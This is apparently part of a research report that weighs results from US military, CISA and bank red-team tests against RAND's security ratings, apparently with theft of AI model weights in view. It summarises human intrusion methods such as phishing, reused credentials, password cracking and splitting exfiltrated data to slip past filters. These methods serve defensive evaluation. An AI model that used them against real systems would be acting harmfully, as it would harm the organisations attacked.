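DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025, before the spread of offensive AI tools that Sperisen and colleagues described in 2026. DOT&E supported more than 70 assessment events, including six persistent campaigns and 16 exercises with simulated effects on missions. It reports that red teams "are finding it harder to gain and retain access" and, in the same sentence, asks for more resources to increase the teams' capabilities.

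Some of the difficulty comes from the rules of engagement. Commands were willing to allow controlled, low-impact effects but were cautious about anything that might jeopardize their training goals. A real attacker would not have this concern. The restriction matters less for data theft than for sabotage, because a thief usually does not want to disrupt anything.

In the persistent campaigns, red teams also used their access at commands around the world to attack targets in other regions, a weakness that no single command can correct. Similarly, in fiscal 2018, one team's intrusion at one command allowed a second team to attack another command, because the two networks had a trust relationship. DOT&E adds that missions now share cloud services, which concentrates risks that used to be separate. An organisation may therefore be no harder to enter than the weakest partner whose connections it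 accepts.

DOT&E also sponsored nine physical missions in fiscal 2025. "Close access teams" tested whether an intruder could enter protected buildings and get from there into the networks. They found vulnerabilities at "multiple" facilities that made later computer access possible. These missions are relevant to RAND's estimate for evading physical access controls, which its experts scored 1 for OC3 attackers, meaning a success rate of at most 20 percent. But DOT&E does not publish how many of the nine teams got in. At least five would have to succeed to rule out a score of 1 with 95 percent confidence, and even then only if the missions were comparable and the teams were no stronger than OC3.

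### Tests of weapon systems

DOT&E also oversees tests of new weapons, which contain computers and often rely on commercial software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed reports on selected systems the military tested between 2012 and 2017. Testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could have stopped a mission. They took control of systems using relatively simple tools and techniques and largely went undetected, partly because of basic faults such as poor password management and unencrypted communications. Officials in charge of the weapons had believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

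In the most quoted example, a team of two got into a weapon system in an hour and had complete control within a day, according to a GAO passage quoted in Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* In headcount and time, this is well within the limits of OC3 and not far above those of OC2. AFCEA's *GAO: U.S. Weapon Systems Easily Hacked* quotes a better result for the defence, in which another weapon system kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders" (people who can get close to the equipment).

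Both examples show how much a test's result depends on where the testers start. A two-person team that can connect a laptop to the equipment has already done what would be hardest for an outsider. To publish its findings, GAO left out the systems' names and many details of the vulnerabilities, so the one-hour intrusion cannot be matched to one of RAND's attack vectors.

GAO states further limits on its evidence. It interviewed staff from nine weapon programmes, chosen for variety and not at random, so their views can't be generalised to all programmes. Each example applies only to the system it came from. The results describe each system only at the time of the test, and developers may have corrected a flaw before the weapon reached the troops. But GAO also thought that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total, because the military had not tested every programme and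 the tests did not include the full range of threats.

DOT&E's yearly reports come closer to giving a rate. In fiscal 2025 it judged six of 12 systems "survivable", meaning roughly that they could withstand enemy attack and still do their job. Over the previous nine years it judged 40 of 132 survivable, or 30 percent. The fiscal 2025 failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities, but survivability also covers missiles, jamming and other threats, so these figures are not breach rates.

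The rise from 30 to 50 percent is also weak evidence of progress. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of passing, six or more out of 12 would pass about 12 percent of the time. The selection of systems also differs from year to year. The older figure is more reliable because it comes from a larger sample, and it is consistent with GAO's finding that serious vulnerabilities were common in weapon systems. Weapon systems differ from office networks and computing clusters, so the comparison suggests at most that high stakes and large budgets don't by themselves produce good security.

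### Whether repeated testing hardens a command

Red teams test the commands repeatedly, unlike most of the organisations they test. DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2023 that the commands "almost always" do better in later assessments. It noted that some well-defended parts of their networks had been through several rounds of testing and had adopted some Zero Trust principles.

In the clearest case, from fiscal 2018, an assessment found several vulnerabilities at a major command. The command's leaders reported the problem to their superiors and made the repairs a top priority. Within 60 days the command had fixed every vulnerability, and the assessment team had checked the fixes.

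Tests achieve little if nobody has to fix the flaws they find. DISA ran thousands of test attacks on military systems in the early 1990s, but the Pentagon had no general requirement to correct the flaws they exposed. Three years after Brock's 1996 testimony, GAO's *DOD Information Security* reported that serious weaknesses continued. Assessments since 2003 have put more emphasis on repair. DOT&E gives its findings to network owners, and in joint events attackers and defenders correct problems together almost as soon as they find them.

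The Navy also got better at detecting attacks in fiscal 2025. Ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, which DOT&E attributes to defence specialists on board and the responses they had planned beforehand. DOT&E gives no percentage, so the improvement can't be compared directly with the 4 percent detection rate of the early 1990s.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because the red teams were losing experienced people in the same years that they found the commands harder to attack. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E wrote that the teams had lost many of their skilled and expert members over the previous several years and would need many years to replace them. A weaker team may fail where a stronger one succeeded even if the target has not changed. To separate the two explanations, DOT&E would need to send the same team, with the same preparation, against a frequently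 tested command and a similar untested one. It has not published such a comparison.

Commands may also improve most on the faults that red teams already know how to find. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E was still discovering vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had missed, and older systems widely believed to be safe turned out to have later additions that could let an attacker in. Correcting every finding makes a command safer from the team that made the findings, but it is less certain how much safer it makes the command from a state with different methods.

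Even so, testers, defenders and DOT&E's summaries all report improvement, and staff losses are unlikely to explain all of it. Correcting flaws does hinder attackers, at least those with modest resources. Defenses seem to have improved first at the perimeter and in detection, while movement inside the network remained easy for longer.

The recent military results therefore probably understate how vulnerable the average company in RAND's ratings is. With only SL1 protection, that company may never have had an external review, so it is more like a command before its first assessment than one that has been assessed several times. The older results, from before regular testing, may be a closer match in this respect, even though the technology has changed completely.

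Further progress may soon be harder to measure. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a reorganisation in 2025 left DOT&E's remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The cuts removed people who plan and evaluate tests but did not directly reduce the red teams, which belong to other parts of the military. A smaller office could report fewer vulnerabilities even if the networks were no safer.

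## CISA's pooled results from civilian networks

Between October 2018 and September 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners ran more than 450 penetration tests of civilian agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators. CISA published statistics on them every year. This set of tests is much larger than most and covers ordinary offices as well as well-defended sites. Most of the published "success rates" don't measure what is needed to check RAND's ratings, although they appear to.

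### What an assessment involves

CISA calls the test a risk and vulnerability assessment, or RVA. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA's account of one RVA at a healthcare organisation, describes it as a two-week penetration test of an entire organisation. In the first week, the testers attack from outside by probing internet-facing systems and sending phishing emails, which try to trick staff into running a malicious file or giving away a password. In the second week, they start with a connection to the internal network but no account on it, and try to achieve domain compromise, which means control of the system that manages the organisation's accounts and computers. They use open-source and commercial tools. RVAs vary, and may also cover databases, wireless networks and web applications.

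The testers have two weeks, which is less time than an OC2 or OC3 attacker has. But they work as a team, and their connection in the second week lets them skip the step that is hardest for an outsider. They look for the easiest way in that won't disrupt the organisation's work.

According to CISA (2024), risk and vulnerability assessments (RVAs) go to federal civilian agencies, high-priority infrastructure operators and selected state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The Coast Guard runs the same kind of test on maritime infrastructure. More organisations ask for an RVA than CISA can assess. The agency chooses among them based on its director's priorities and current threats, according to Gabriel Davis, a CISA official quoted in *CISA*, The Record's article on the fiscal 2022 results. The sample therefore consists of volunteers that CISA considered important or at risk.

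### The coding and the leading findings

The testers classify their results using MITRE ATT&CK, the MITRE Corporation's public catalogue of attack methods. ATT&CK has 14 "tactics", the attacker's aims at each stage, such as initial access or exfiltration (copying data out). Under each tactic it lists "techniques", the means of achieving it. The fiscal 2023 results cover 11 of the 14 tactics.

The most important technique here is "valid accounts", which means logging in as a legitimate user. Testers may use a former employee's account, an administrator account that still has the manufacturer's default password, or an account whose password they stole or guessed. In fiscal 2023, this technique made up 41 percent of the results for initial access, 42 percent for keeping a foothold, 45 percent for gaining higher privileges and 14 percent for avoiding detection. CISA notes that testers often reuse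 one account for several of these purposes, so the four figures partly count the same break-ins.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Leading techniques for initial access |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 | Phishing links 45.5% |
| 2020 | 37 | Phishing links 49%; valid accounts 11.8%; flaws in public-facing applications 11.8% |
| 2021 | 112 | Valid accounts 51%; phishing links 36% |
| 2022 | 121 | Valid accounts 54%; phishing links 33% |
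| 2023 | 143 | Valid accounts 41.3%; phishing links 26.3% |

For fiscal 2023, the analysis and CISA's announcement of it both give a count of 143, but the accompanying infographic, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, gives 145. CISA does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect anything below.

Some journalists mistook these results, which came from the government's own testers, for statistics about real attacks. The Record reported that more than half of all cyberattacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure involved valid accounts. A year later, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that attackers had used valid accounts in two in five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure.

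### What the percentages are percentages of

CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment (RVA) Mapped to the MITRE ATT&CK* infographic for fiscal 2019 reports that testers used a phishing link to gain initial access in 45.5 percent of the RVAs, or 20 of 44. The figures for other techniques, such as 22.7 and 13.6 percent, also correspond to whole numbers of assessments (10 and 6). So for this one year, we have a success rate per organisation for a single method. With 44 trials, its 95 percent interval is roughly 30 to 61 percent.

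From the next year on, CISA described its percentages in two ways. CISA (2021) says that testers got in with phishing links "49 percent of the time", which suggests a success rate, but that valid accounts "made up 11.8 percent of successful attempts", which suggests a share of successes. Both figures are more likely shares of successes. Phishing attachments are listed at 9.8 percent, which is impossible as a share of 37 assessments, because three would be 8.1 percent and four would be 10.8. All the initial-access figures fit a total of 51 successes, including 25 from phishing links, five from attachments, and six each from valid accounts and public-facing applications.

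The fiscal 2021 analysis has the same problem. CISA (2022) attributes 51 percent "of successful attempts" to valid accounts, then writes in the next paragraph that phishing links were successful 36 percent of the time. Read alone, the second figure suggests that more than a third of phishing attempts worked. For fiscal 2022, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes CISA's figure for valid accounts as 54 percent "of successful attempts". The Record reports that phishing links succeeded 33 percent of the time that year, and that defences on staff devices blocked 78 percent of the links or attachments tested. That leaves 22 percent unblocked, so 33 percent is unlikely to be a success rate per message.

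The fiscal 2023 infographic has the least ambiguous wording and is the clearest case of a wrong label. It describes each percentage as "the success rate for that technique across 145 RVA assessments". The twelve percentages for initial access add up to 100, apart from rounding. There is no reason for the success rates of separate techniques to add up to 100, since several can work against the same organisation. The figure for valid accounts, 41.28 percent, also can't be a share of the assessments, since 59 of 143 is 41.26 percent and 60 of 145 is 41.38 percent.

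All twelve figures fit a total of 327 successes:

| Technique for initial access, fiscal 2023 | Published figure | Successes out of 327 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts | 41.28% | 135 |
| Phishing links | 26.30% | 86 |
| Password cracking | 9.48% | 31 |
| Flaws in public-facing applications, and two other kinds of phishing | 17.43% together | 57 |
| Six rarer techniques | 5.52% together | 18 |

If the rarest techniques succeeded once each, 327 successes is the only total that reproduces every figure. CISA has not published the counts, so this is an inference from the rounding, but it is hard to see what else would produce the match. The same arithmetic gives 290 successes for movement between computers, 208 for collecting data and 123 for exfiltration. The 41 percent is therefore a share of successes, not the probability that an attempt to use a valid account works.

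The analysis's wording does not reliably show whether a percentage is a share of successes or of organisations. For example, it states that testers captured credentials by impersonating a trusted network service "in 13% of assessments", but that figure matches a share of the 693 credential-theft successes implied by the infographic, not a share of organisations.

A technique's share of successes can change while its success rate stays the same. Suppose phishing works against 40 of 100 organisations in each of two successive years, while valid accounts work against 10 in the first year and 45 in the second. Phishing's share of the successes falls from 80 to 47 percent. Cybersecurity Dive saw "a silver lining" in the decline of valid accounts from more than half of successes in fiscal 2022 to 41 percent in 2023. That share could have fallen because organisations improved their passwords, or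 equally because testers recorded more successes with other techniques.

### How many organisations kept the testers out

CISA does not say in any of its yearly analyses how many organisations resisted the testers, so readers can't calculate a breach rate. In its fiscal 2021 conclusion, CISA wrote that testers had raised their privileges, moved through networks and reached sensitive information, but did not say at how many of the 112 organisations.

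The reconstructed counts set upper limits, because a technique can't have worked at more organisations than it has successes. In fiscal 2023, phishing links gave initial access at no more than 86 of 143 organisations, or 60 percent. The limit is about 85 percent if attachments and other phishing emails are included, and 15 percent for flaws in public-facing applications. Exfiltration succeeded 123 times, so at least 20 assessments recorded no success. The testers may not have tried to copy anything out in those assessments, so the organisations didn't necessarily stop a theft.

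The true figures may be close to these ceilings. Across all 11 tactics, the highest count for any technique in fiscal 2023 is 135, for valid accounts, which is below the 143 assessments. If CISA had counted every login or scan separately, the most common techniques would probably have gone well past 143, so each technique seems to count at most once per assessment under a given tactic. If so, phishing links worked at 68 percent of organisations in fiscal 2020 (25 of 37) and 60 percent in fiscal 2023, after 45.5 percent in fiscal 2019. This second inference is weaker than the first, because another counting rule could produce the same pattern.

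Such rates would be roughly in line with RAND's ratings for social engineering, or a little below them. The experts gave OC2 attackers a 4, meaning 60 to 80 percent, and OC3 attackers a 5. The testers had only about a week for attacks from outside, and emailed links are one of several kinds of deception. Some RVAs may also have left out phishing, which would mean the rate was higher among organisations that faced it. So the results don't give much reason to lower the ratings.

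The ceiling of 15 percent for public-facing applications is further from RAND's table, where exploiting already patched flaws scores 4 for both OC2 and OC3. But the two figures measure different things, because RAND's vector includes flaws in internal systems, which an intruder can use after getting in by another route. Testers who want the easiest way in may also stop looking for software flaws once a password works. The low figure suggests that the experts' score of 4 does not mainly reflect break-ins through public-facing applications.

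The most striking case is valid accounts, which gave initial access at 135 of 143 organisations (94 percent) if the count is per assessment. That rate would be a 5 on RAND's scale, whereas the experts gave exposed credentials a 3 for an OC2 attacker and a 4 for an OC3 attacker. But many of those logins probably did not come from outside.

### Successes that began inside

The healthcare RVA took place in January 2023, which falls in fiscal 2023. In the first week, the testers found no easily exploitable flaw in the organisation's external systems. Security software blocked their malicious files, or the files failed to connect back to them. They then sent a link to a fake login page, and twelve employees entered their passwords. The testers could not use these passwords to get in, because few systems were reachable from the internet and the cloud accounts required a second proof of identity.

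In the second week, with a connection to the internal network, the team compromised the domain by four routes and reached sensitive information by a fifth. The weaknesses were familiar: easily guessed or cracked passwords, default passwords, misconfigured services, and a server missing an old security update. The organisation had effective antivirus software and network segmentation, and its staff detected some of the testers' activity.

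The team used the default passwords from inside the building's network, but CISA's appendix to this account lists them as "Valid Accounts" under initial access. If CISA coded the pooled data the same way, this organisation added at least one success to the initial-access total even though every attempt from outside had failed. The fiscal 2023 analysis also says that testers can reach valid accounts from inside or outside the network, but it doesn't separate the two. The 94 percent therefore can't be the rate at which outsiders get in. It may be close to the rate at which testers already connected to the network find a working password.

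This would also help to explain why valid accounts rose from 11.8 percent of successes in fiscal 2020 to 51 percent a year later. Organisations' passwords are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year. A change in how testers coded internal logins, or in how many RVAs had an internal phase, could also have caused the increase, but CISA does not explain it.

The healthcare case has the same pattern as the Pentagon's fiscal 2023 exercises, in which red teams failed to breach the perimeter at most commands but generally succeeded once inside. It is also consistent with the experts' score of 5 for an OC3 attacker who expands illegitimate access. However, the same administrators had left all four routes open, so the routes are not independent trials, and CISA chose to publish this case, so it may not be typical. The red team's failure in the first week also doesn't show that the perimeter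 would have stopped a criminal group, because CISA's procedures at the time excluded certain attacks that could have bypassed the second proof of identity.

### The Coast Guard's figures

Two figures in the fiscal 2023 analysis are rates per organisation, and both come from the Coast Guard's assessments. In 89 percent of those assessments, testers reached domain administrator accounts by cracking password hashes, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords, and 94.4 percent of the organisations had default passwords in place. CISA doesn't state the number of assessments, but the smallest that fits both figures is 18, with 16 and 17 positive results respectively.

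If the number was 18, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound for password cracking is 69 percent. RAND's experts gave password guessing and cracking a 2 for OC2 attackers and a 3, which means at most 60 percent, for OC3 attackers. At face value, then, the Coast Guard's result contradicts both ratings.

However, the comparison is not fair. A tester has to obtain the hashes before cracking them, and a connection to the internal network makes that much easier. RAND's score covers that earlier step too. If outsiders could reach the same position in half of their operations, the 89 percent would fall to about 44 percent, which is a 3 on RAND's scale. The targets may also have been weaker than RAND's average company. Default passwords at nearly every organisation suggest that many maritime operators had not reached SL1. The result is better evidence about a disloyal employee or an intruder who already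 has a foothold, and for them the experts' score of 3 looks too low.

The figure for default passwords measures how common the weakness is, not how often testers exploited it. The fourth annual edition of the U.S. Coast Guard's *Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment* found default credentials in use at 71 percent of organisations. The earlier figure was 94.4 percent, but the drop is weak evidence of improvement because the earlier sample had perhaps 18 organisations and the later one covered different organisations. The Coast Guard report states its denominator, which makes it more useful for checking a rating than most of CISA's larger series.

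### CISA's warning and the end of the series

CISA warns on *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, the web page that introduces the series, that because of the limited sample size the data "should not be considered a rigorous statistical representation" of organisations in the United States. CISA also notes in its fiscal 2023 analysis that the number of assessments varies by sector.

Sample size is probably less of a problem than relying on volunteers, who aren't typical, and reporting shares of successes instead of success rates. For a random sample of 143 organisations, the margin of error on a success rate would be about eight percentage points, less than half the width of one of RAND's bands. A larger sample would reduce that error but wouldn't fix the other two problems. CISA could fix the reporting without running another test by publishing, for each technique, the number of organisations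 where testers tried it and the number where it worked.

CISA appears not to have published an analysis of any year after fiscal 2023. Two CISA pages, one from July 2025 and one from that October, still listed the fiscal 2023 analysis, from September 2024, as the newest. The Coast Guard has continued its own series, and *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* (Sivesind, 2026) describes a fifth annual edition based on 42 operations by the service's cyber protection teams.

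News outlets reported in 2025 that CISA had laid off its red team. CISA called the reporting inaccurate in a public statement. It said it had ended contracts where it found savings and duplicated work, that this did not affect the employment of CISA personnel, and that its red teams continued "without interruption".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people who work for a contractor are not CISA personnel and could have lost their red-team jobs without making CISA's statement false. The number of experienced testers who remained matters for future evidence, but the statement gives no numbers for either contractors or staff. It is also about red teams and doesn't mention RVAs, so it doesn't explain why the yearly analyses stopped.

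## Three CISA red-team operations followed from start to finish

CISA also runs red-team operations, in which its testers spend months on one organisation and try to stay unnoticed. Between February 2023 and November 2024, it published detailed accounts of three such operations. Three cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the accounts include failed steps in operations that mostly succeeded, a detail missing from CISA's pooled figures.

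| | 2022 operation (advisory AA23-059A) | SILENTSHIELD, 2023 (AA24-193A) | Operation published in November 2024 (AA24-326A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Large infrastructure organisation with several sites | Large federal civilian agency | Infrastructure organisation |
| Notice | The organisation asked for the test; a few staff knew the details | None to the defenders | The organisation asked for the test; a few staff knew the details |
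| Length | Three months | About eight months, including three of open cooperation | About three months |
| Goal | Two sensitive servers | Domain compromise and routes into other networks | Sensitive systems, including the industrial network |
| Knowledge at the start | Public sources | Public sources | No prior knowledge of the organisation's technology |
| Result | Domain compromise, but neither server reached | Domain compromise, access to critical systems and to a partner's computer | Domain compromise and some sensitive systems, but not the industrial network |
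| Detection | None in the covert phase | Security centre unaware until the team told it after five months | Partial, after CISA had warned the organisation of a flaw |

### The 2022 operation: the domain but not the targets

The first organisation was a fairly hard target. CISA (2023) credits it with a "mature cyber posture", and it regularly tested its network and paid to fix what the tests found. The red team looked at more than three million internet addresses and found nothing easy to exploit, so it had to deceive the staff.

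The team sent tailored emails to seven people. It built rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting, where a button downloaded a malicious file. Two people ran the file, at two different sites. The team then used the organisation's internal directory to pick targets for a second round of emails, and one more person ran the file. This person was an ordinary user who had unnecessary administrator rights over a server. The server was badly configured, and the team used it to compromise the domain.

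The trusted agents had named two servers as the team's targets. The team took control of three workstations connected to them but never got into either server. A multifactor authentication prompt blocked the login to one, and the team ran out of time before it could carry out a plan it considered viable for reaching the other. CISA believes the team could have gone further, but this is the testers' own assessment of work they did not finish.

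A criminal group wouldn't have had to stop after three months, so the team's running out of time is weak evidence that the first server was secure. The second failure is more informative because a specific defence caused it, although the team also had no time to look for a way around that defence.

Several smaller steps also failed. The team obtained scrambled passwords for 610 service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, but couldn't crack any of them. It also found no useful passwords on openly shared drives. These failures slowed the team early on. Later it found a working password for a management system, but a login page controlled by the organisation blocked it, and the team had to reach the system another way.

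The organisation was much worse at noticing intruders than at keeping them out. Nobody detected the red team during the covert phase. The team then carried out 13 conspicuous actions to provoke a response. Ten got no response, including the transfer of a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer. In the other three cases, defenders isolated a machine that was collecting information about the network, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack.

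### SILENTSHIELD: two separate ways in

CISA is allowed to test federal agencies without asking them first, and it does so in its SILENTSHIELD assessments, which imitate a long intrusion by a foreign state. CISA reports that in early 2023 its red team found that one of the target agency's web servers lacked a security update. The agency left the flaw open for three months, and the team used it to get in.

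This gave the team access to the part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system for servers. In an old backup file, the team found the scrambled password of a privileged account, which was weak enough to crack quickly. The password worked on much of the Solaris network, but not on machines where administrators had changed it. The team then captured a second account's password and gained control of the whole Solaris network, including sensitive databases.

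The team still could not cross into the agency's Windows network, where most of the office systems were, because it had no valid account there. CISA thinks a real attacker might eventually have crossed by guessing passwords or finding leaked ones. The team got in separately by sending phishing emails to several employees who often dealt with the public, one of whom ran a malicious file.

The Windows network had few internal barriers. A former employee had left a file of readable passwords on a shared drive, and two of the accounts in it had broad privileges and passwords more than eight years old. The agency's identity management system blocked some common ways of misusing credentials, but those two accounts were not enrolled in it. The team compromised the domain and confirmed that it could reach the agency's most critical servers, which had no noticeable extra protection.

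The team then tried to move into other agencies whose networks trusted this agency's. At the first partner it cracked a password, but the account had too few rights to be useful. The team followed that partner's connections to a second partner, where another weak password gave it access to a computer. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, partly because the networks have different owners.

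The team used the flaw in the web server about two weeks before a ready-made exploit appeared in a popular open-source toolkit, so it probably needed more skill than the novices in Holm and Sommestad's experiment, who depended on such toolkits. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw, though the advisory is somewhat unclear about whether this happened on the agency's server. If it did, a real intruder exploited the flaw without any of the arrangements that make people suspicious of tests.

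### How five months passed without an alarm

The agency's security operations centre, the unit that watches for attacks, learned of the operation only when the red team told it five months in. Detection could have taken much longer if the team had not done so. By then the agency had lost some of the evidence because it kept logs for only 60 to 90 days.

Security software detected several of the team's tools, including the original phishing file, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the Solaris network and never told the security centre. The team could watch them investigate, and reinstalled its software under a different name and with a different outside connection. Staff also discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the team controlled.

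A bug in one of the team's remote-control programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. This failure is particularly relevant to theft, but CISA does not say how much of the traffic was outbound, and 8 gigabytes is a small fraction of the terabytes that a frontier model's weights take up.

The agency's defenders had practiced against internal red teams, but those teams used a narrower set of methods. After the defenders identified one of the CISA team's malicious files, they wrote rules that caught several similar files but missed the team's six other systems for controlling infected machines. The military commands that red teams test repeatedly may have the same weakness.

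### The 2024 case: a leftover from an earlier test

In the third operation, which CISA (2024) announced that November, phishing failed. The team sent tailored emails to 13 people, and one of them ran two malicious files. The organisation used two security products on its workstations, and the team had learned of only one beforehand. The other stopped the files and raised an alert, but nobody read it.

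The team resumed searching the organisation's internet-facing systems. On a web server with outdated software, it found a working back door that somebody else had left. According to CISA, the back door probably came from the organisation's programme for inviting outsiders to find and report flaws. The security staff had warned management about the outdated software, and management had accepted the risk. After an outsider exploited the flaw, the staff installed a protective filter but set it only to monitor traffic, so it blocked nothing.

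Inside the network, the main weaknesses were poor separation and stored credentials. The team took 61 private keys and a readable password from a shared drive that held hundreds of users' files. Within a week it had lasting access to four servers, and about two weeks after entry it had compromised the domain. It reached six sensitive systems through a single management server.

The team tried to crack the passwords of 115 service accounts and failed on all of them. The trusted agents gave the team four ranges of network addresses to reach. It got into three but found no path to the fourth, which held the industrial devices that control physical equipment. It did get into an operator's control screen, which it left alone because little time remained, but found no way from there to the devices. It also infected administrators' workstations, hoping somebody would carry one to a more sensitive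 network. As far as the team could tell, nobody did, and it lost access to the workstations after several weeks.

This organisation's defences reacted to more of the 13 conspicuous actions than the defences of the organisation tested in 2022 had, though many of the reactions were automatic. A filter apparently stopped the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data. The team then succeeded by sending the data in smaller pieces. Hours later, the defenders cut off the computer that had sent it.

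### When testers report their own way in

CISA's teams report serious flaws during a test, because a real attacker could use them in the meantime, and this can change the test. In the 2024 case, CISA officially notified the organisation of the outdated software and the back door. The defenders took the website off the public internet, though they left the server running, and began to look for intruders. A week later they declared an incident. Over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines and kept it away from many sensitive systems.

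A real thief would not have sent that notification. The defenders had overlooked the phishing alert and didn't know about the back door, so it might have been some time before they started looking. Their success shows that they could track down an intruder once they had a reason to look, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would have noticed the intrusion on their own.

The team also received help that a thief would not get. When defenders discovered the team on the management server, the trusted agents told them the intruder was CISA. In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut the server down, considerably disrupting its business. Later, the team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders should stop removing the team and only record what they saw. The team's results after that point are closer to those of a test in which the testers are given an account.

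The domain compromise probably doesn't have this weakness. The team took control of the domain about two weeks after entry, and the defenders spent several weeks removing the team before they stood down. The defenders therefore seem to have already been hunting for the intruders at the time, although they were mostly looking at a different part of the network.

In SILENTSHIELD the same practice had almost no effect. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update. The agency also did not investigate the affected machines thoroughly, so the team kept its access.

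### Two more organisations in August 2026

CISA published a newer advisory, AA26-237A, in August 2026 on two tests it ran at the same time with similar methods, one at a government organisation and one at a water utility. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt*, calls the advisory a rare public report and notes that both organisations had asked to be tested.

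At the government organisation, the team found a web application that still had default passwords and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. The phishing gave it access to four workstations and eventually to the domain, sensitive systems and cloud services. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that thousands of false alarms had buried the alerts about the team. Analysts dismissed one genuine alert because they couldn't work out who owned the system it came from. The team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

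Three employees of the water utility clicked on a malicious link, but its security centre isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. According to Starks, the team also failed with another approach, for which it had help from staff who knew about the test (the "trusted agents"). The trusted agents then gave the team access to a computer so that the test could continue as if nobody had detected the phishing. From that computer, the team compromised the domain and reached sensitive systems, the cloud and a gateway to the industrial network. The team could not control the gateway remotely because the gateway could not connect to the internet, and the defenders isolated it.

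The headline of Paganini (2026), *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, describes both tests as full compromises. For the water utility, this is true only of an attacker who already has a foothold. An outsider with the same skills would have had to start again within 20 minutes. A later attempt might have succeeded, but the test did not measure that.

### How much weight a few cases can bear

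In the first three operations, no single way in worked every time:

| Step | 2022 | SILENTSHIELD | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry through an internet-facing system | Nothing exploitable found | Worked | Worked |
| Entry by phishing | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Cracking service-account passwords | 0 of 610 | Worked | 0 of 115 |
| Finding stored passwords or keys | Worked | Worked | Worked |
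| Domain compromise | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Reaching the most sensitive targets | Failed | Worked | Worked in part |

The red team got in through phishing in two of the three operations and through internet-facing flaws in two. It got in all three times because it could try both. Two successes in three trials are compatible with any score from 1 to 5 on RAND's scale, so the phishing results neither confirm nor contradict the score of 5 that the experts gave social engineering by an OC3 attacker.

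The 725 password attempts, all unsuccessful, are closer to two trials than to 725, because all the passwords at one organisation follow the same policy. They therefore don't show that the success rate is below about 0.4 percent, as 725 independent failures would. In the 2022 operation, the team cracked an individual user's password after finding some of that user's other passwords and noticing the pattern in them, which may count as a success in RAND's sense.

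All three operations achieved domain compromise, which gives a lower bound of 37 percent on the success rate. The 2026 tests add one success and, if the water utility counts as a failure for outsiders, one failure. Four successes out of five lower the bound only slightly, to 34 percent. For an attacker who already has a foothold, five successes out of five give a bound of 55 percent. That fits the experts' rating of 5 for an OC3 attacker who expands illegitimate access, and would rule out a 1 or a 2.

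These bounds would be valid only if CISA had not chosen the cases for their results. It publishes few of its operations and picks them for the lessons they offer, which favours dramatic ones. However, the 2024 advisory provides some evidence that these three are not outliers. In it, CISA says that gaining access to the central account system is "not unusual for most of CISA's Red Team engagements" and that defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly are rare. CISA knows the unpublished results, so this remark is stronger evidence than a fourth case would be, even though it gives no number.

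The comparison with RAND's attacker classes is rough because the advisories don't give the size or cost of the teams. Months of work by professionals with commercial, open-source and some custom tools suggest an OC3 attacker, even where the team was imitating a state. The organisation in the 2022 operation was probably better protected than RAND's average company, so the team's success there is stronger evidence than its success against the federal agency, which had eight-year-old passwords in a readable file.

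The industrial networks are the clearest case of a successful defence. In the 2024 case and at the water utility, the team looked for a way into an industrial network and failed, despite controlling the domain. These failures are consistent with the score of 2 that RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers for digital access to isolated networks. But two failures only put the success rate below 78 percent, and neither advisory shows that the network was completely isolated. In the 2024 case, the team also had little time left when it reached the operator's screen.

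## Tests of banks and commercial clients

After the water utility's defenders shut out CISA's red team, the trusted agents gave the team a computer so the test could continue. European bank tests include plans for this kind of help, called a "leg-up". A leg-up makes a test more useful to the bank but harder to compare with RAND's ratings, particularly because financial supervisors tend to publish lessons from the tests rather than success rates. Commercial testers do publish breach rates, often above 90 percent, but they benefit from high figures.

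### How testing became a duty

The UK's financial regulators test banks, insurers and other important firms through a programme called CBEST, which had been running for ten years when the Bank of England published its *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). Similar tests began in the Netherlands in 2016 under a framework called TIBER (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019). The European Central Bank published a version for the whole EU, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In these programmes, specialists first investigate who is likely to attack the firm and how. A red team then copies those attackers' methods on the firm's live systems.

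In most of the EU, the tests were voluntary until the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply on 17 January 2025. Firms that the authorities select must now undergo a test at least every three years. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) applies this requirement to the large banks under ECB supervision that regulators class as systemically important, although the ECB can add or remove banks.

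### One test from start to finish

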